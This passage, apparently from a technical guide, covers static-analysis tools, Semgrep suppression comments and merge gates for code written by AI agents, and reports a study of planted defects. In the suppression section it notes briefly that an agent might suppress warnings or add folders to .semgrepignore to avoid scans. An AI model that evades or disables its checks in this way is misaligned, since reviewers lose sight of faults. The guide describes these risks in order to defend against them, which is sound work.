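The rule also misses a handler that prints "something went wrong" before it returns `{}`, because the pattern allows nothing in the handler except the `return`. Adding an ellipsis before the `return` would catch these handlers, but it would also flag ones that record the error properly. Sarj's *no-sentinel-return-on-except*, a lint rule for the same problem, doesn't flag a handler that logs the exception before returning. This is reasonable for a team that reads its logs, but less reasonable for a vibe coder who never opens them.

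The example rule probably also has a gap when several `except` clauses follow one another. In Thome's *Addressing bandit feedback*, a GitLab developer switched two similar rules to looser, text-based matching so that they could handle such a series. The example rule also doesn't name `BaseException`, Python's broader category, which includes a user's request to stop the program. CodeQL's *Except block handles ‘BaseException’* describes a ready-made check for it.

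### What other tools examine

Semgrep's main strength is that a team can add a rule in a few minutes. Other tools detect things that Semgrep's patterns can't express well:

| Kind of tool | What it examines | A fault it can find in the shop | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linters (ESLint, Ruff, Pylint) | Common mistakes and style, mostly within a file | A variable that nothing uses | A discount with the wrong percentage |
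| Type checkers (mypy, TypeScript's compiler) | Whether values fit their declared types | `order.totl` instead of `order.total` | The same mistake when `order` has the type `any` |
| SonarQube | Bugs, smells, complexity and copied blocks | A price function with too many branches | A very short copied calculation |
| CodeQL | A database of the program, including how data moves through it | Customer input that reaches the database through several files | A project convention that nobody has written a query for |
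| ast-grep | The structure of code, much like Semgrep | Calls to an old price function, which it can also rewrite | Input that passes through variables on its way to the database |
| Clone detectors (jscpd, CPD) | Repeated sequences of words and symbols | A long block pasted into two pages | The same calculation written in another way |
| Architecture checks (import-linter, ArchUnit) | Which parts of the program use which others | Storage code that imports a web page | A bad design within one part |

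CodeQL usually takes more setup than Semgrep because it has to build a database before it can search. GitHub makes CodeQL and lets open-source projects use it for free, but charges for use on private code.

Static-analysis tools find faults in real AI-written code, but they only help if somebody runs them and acts on the results. In one project that Liu and colleagues examined, ESLint flagged a group of settings in which Claude had included `lazyConnect` twice. In Intel's camera software librealsense, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. Pylint reports such mistakes, but more than three weeks passed before a maintainer fixed this one.

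Examples like these show what the tools can find, but not how much they miss. Measuring that requires code with known faults.

### Nine free tools and 31 planted defects

In a separate part of her study, Wynter checked whether free tools would have found the defects planted in the 25 pull requests. She ran nine tools with their default or standard settings on the files each pull request changed and the files that contained a defect. A tool got credit if it reported the problem within three lines of the defect. For a missing test, a relevant report anywhere in the file was enough. Wynter checked every match by hand and rejected three that were unrelated to the defect.

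| Tool | Defects in languages it covers | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Rust compiler with Clippy, its linter | 10 | 6 |
| Semgrep Community Edition | 31 | 2 |
| Pylint | 7 | 1 |
| SonarQube Community Build | 9 | 1 |
| Ruff | 7 | 0 |
| ESLint | 1 | 0 |
| clang-tidy (C++) | 12 | 0 |
| cppcheck (C++) | 12 | 0 |
| PMD (Java) | 1 | 0 |
| All nine together | 31 | 8 |

The separate results add up to ten because some tools found the same defects. Pylint, for example, reported all four broken calls in a Python pull request, and SonarQube reported one of them. Ruff reported none, probably because it checks each file separately, while Pylint also looks up how other files define a function.

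The Rust build did best because some projects had written their rules into their build settings. Three of the planted defects made packages depend on each other in a circle, which Rust refuses to build. The compiler also enforced one project's ban on "unsafe" code, which bypasses some of Rust's memory checks, because the ban was in the project's build settings. Rules enforced by the build are useful for anyone who doesn't read the code, since an agent can't easily overlook a rule that stops the program from building.

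The remaining 23 defects were violations of conventions and layering rules, or missing tests that the project required for new components. No free tool includes such rules by default. The commercial checker CodeAssure, which already had each project's rules, found all 31 defects, although it reported seven only in part.

Wynter did not write project-specific rules for the free tools, although Semgrep and SonarQube accept them. Some would be short. For example, a Semgrep rule that stops storage code from importing web pages needs a pattern for the import and a setting that limits the rule to the storage folder. Missing tests are harder to detect with Semgrep because its patterns match code that exists, so a small script that compares the list of components with the list of tests would work better. We don't know how many of the 23 defects these additions would have caught, or how long they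 would have taken to write.

The result of 8 out of 31 is also not a general detection rate, because Wynter chose mostly defects that depend on a project's own rules. The linters would have scored much better on a sample full of undefined names. ESLint and PMD each had only one defect to find, so their scores of zero mean very little. The C++ tool clang-tidy ran without the projects' build settings, which limits what it can analyse.

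None of the tools reported anything on the changed lines of the five correct pull requests, but five small changes are too few to estimate how often the tools raise false alarms.

### False alarms and suppression comments

A static-analysis tool can apply a rule correctly and still flag harmless code. Liu and colleagues give an example from hysteria2, a network tool, in which Copilot wrote code that runs a command through the operating system's shell. This is risky if an outsider can influence the command's text, but in the lines they show, the text is fixed. A developer removed the shell setting anyway, which protects the program if somebody later adds user input to the command.

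False alarms matter more when a warning blocks a merge. Take the earlier project that merges 630 changes in three weeks, and suppose that each scan has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm:

```
630 × 0.05  = 31.5 changes blocked for no good reason
630 × 0.005 ≈ 3
```

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a blocking rule must produce few false alarms. Each one may lead an agent to change correct code or suppress the warning.

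Semgrep suppresses a match if the comment `nosemgrep` is on the match's first line or the line before. The comment applies to every rule unless it names one, as in `nosemgrep: swallowed-exception`. Semgrep still records the finding and marks it "Ignored". On the paid platform, people can review these records and add reasons. Community Edition lacks this feature, so its users have to search for the comments themselves or scan with suppressions turned off.

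Excluding a file from a scan leaves less evidence than suppressing a finding with a comment. If an agent adds the payment folder to `.semgrepignore`, Semgrep doesn't scan the folder and creates no record of what it would have found. Semgrep's documentation warns that developers can edit `.semgrepignore` once it exists, so changes to it should need a person's approval.

Suppressions can also fail. In April 2026, an automated account called HAL9000 opened the pull request *test-infra*, which added a Semgrep rule against broad exception handlers to a software project. The rule's pattern included the comment `# error-propagation: allow`, which was meant to let developers exempt a handler. But Semgrep's syntax tree doesn't contain comments, so the exemption couldn't work as intended. This version had passed every automated check before an automated reviewer found the fault and noted that the rule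 had no test examples.

The revised rule, in the project's CleverThis repository, uses `nosemgrep` instead, with instructions for developers to put it on the `except` line. This probably doesn't work either. According to Semgrep's documentation, the comment must be at the start of the match, and Semgrep's tests for a published rule with a similar pattern, *suppressed-exception-handling-finally-break*, show that its matches start at `try`. A single test with a suppressed handler would have shown whether the comment works.

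### Using a scan to block merges

A scan protects a codebase only if a bad result can stop a change. A *merge gate* is a check that does this. One based on Semgrep could work as follows:

1. The agent opens a pull request, and CI scans it.
2. Semgrep compares the result with the version before the change and reports only new findings.
3. Findings from precise, important rules block the merge, while other findings appear as comments.
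4. CI returns the blocking findings to the agent, with their location and an explanation of what a good repair should achieve.
5. The agent changes the code, and CI repeats the scan, the build and all the tests.
6. If a blocking finding remains after a second or third attempt, the pull request waits for a person.

With Community Edition, one command can do most of the second and third steps:

```bash
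semgrep scan --config rules/blocking --error \
  --baseline-commit "$(git merge-base origin/main HEAD)" \
  --json --output findings.json
```

Semgrep's `--baseline-commit` option hides findings that already existed at the chosen commit, here the point where the agent's branch split from the main codebase. The `--error` option makes the command fail if any findings remain, which blocks the merge if the project requires this check to pass. The last line saves the findings in a format that a script can pass to the agent. Rules that should only produce comments can go in a second folder and run without `--error`.

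A project can introduce a strict rule into old code if the tool reports only new findings. HAL9000's project already had 337 handlers for `Exception`, and the reviewer objected that the rule would make the lint check fail for the whole codebase. The revised version therefore reports violations without blocking anything. With a baseline of existing violations, the project could have blocked new ones from the first day and dealt with the old ones later.

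A baseline also has a disadvantage. It leaves the 337 old handlers in the code, and agents imitate what they find. The gate would block each copy, but the agent would keep spending time writing and removing them. Gradually cleaning up the old handlers would help.

It can be hard to tell whether a finding is new, because an old finding's line number changes when an agent adds lines above it. Liu and colleagues ignored findings that had only moved and counted new ones only on changed lines. This can miss a fault that a change causes elsewhere. For example, if an agent deletes a function but leaves an old call to it, the fault is on the line with the call, which the agent didn't change.

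Teams can decide which rules should block partly by trying them out. Semgrep's paid platform lets a team monitor a rule without showing its findings to developers, then show them as comments, and finally let them block. A free user can do the same by hand. A rule is a good candidate for blocking if 19 of its first 20 findings are real, but it would mostly get in the way if only five are. The example rule for hidden failures should probably start with comments, because legitimate functions like `payment_service_is_up` are common.

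### Do agents write better code when they get the findings?

Models usually improve their code when given a tool's findings, if the findings are as specific as CodeAssure's were in Wynter's experiment. Wynter relates the improvement to earlier research by Olausson and colleagues, who found that the quality of feedback limits how well a model can repair its own code. Wynter also cites a 2025 study by Blyth and colleagues, who gave a model warnings from linters and security scanners to improve the code it had generated.

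The result depends on what researchers measure. In Lunghi and colleagues' experiment, Semgrep raised far fewer alerts, but the programs became only somewhat more secure. Wynter used a separate program to judge the repairs, which is a better test than seeing whether the checker still reports problems.

Wynter compared CodeAssure's verdicts with the scoring program's on 748 runs in which agents either worked alone or used CodeAssure without its deletion check. In 24 of these runs (3.2%), CodeAssure reported that the defect was gone while the scoring program still found it. A gate that relied only on a repeat scan would have let these changes through. Gaps in two of CodeAssure's rules caused 14 of the 24 disagreements.

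Code can also pass a scan but fail to compile. Wynter later tried to compile 851 repairs that had passed the scoring program, and 50 failed, all in Rust or C++. Without a compiler, the agents sometimes called Rust functions that didn't exist. Wynter recommends returning compiler errors to the agent as well, so CI should repeat the build after every repair.

This evidence comes mainly from short programs or small changes with planted defects. It supports giving static-analysis findings to an agent after each change, but it doesn't show how much doing so slows a codebase's decline over hundreds of changes.

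### What static analysis can't judge

Suppose the shop's owner wants the discount code SPRING to take 10% off the goods, but the agent writes a program that also takes 10% off the delivery charge. The program can still be short, well typed and free of warnings. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the program with what the owner wanted, which may not be written anywhere in the code. A team can turn a known requirement into a test or a rule, but a vibe coder often discovers a requirement only when the program violates it.

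Future changes are just as hard to predict from the code alone. After the shop's first discount code, no tool could have determined that a list of codes would be the better design, because that depended on what the owner would ask for later. If the shop had never needed a second code, the single `if` would have been simpler and better.

Language models can help with part of this, since they can read a project's documents as well as its code. Wynter cites a 2026 study by Su and colleagues, who found that models detect violations of explicit architecture decisions well if the code contains enough information, but are worse at detecting violations of implicit decisions. The owner's unspoken plans for the shop are an extreme case of implicit decisions.

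Static analysis can recognise a few meaningless tests, such as one that compares a function with itself, but it can't determine whether an expected price of 91 should have been 90. *Mutation testing* goes further by running the tests on deliberately damaged code. A tool might change the shop's discount from 10% to 20% and check whether any test fails. If the tests all replace the price function with a stand-in, they will still pass, which shows that they check nothing. But a test that expects the wrong price will fail when the discount changes, just as a good test would, so only someone who knows what SPRING should cost can tell the two apart.
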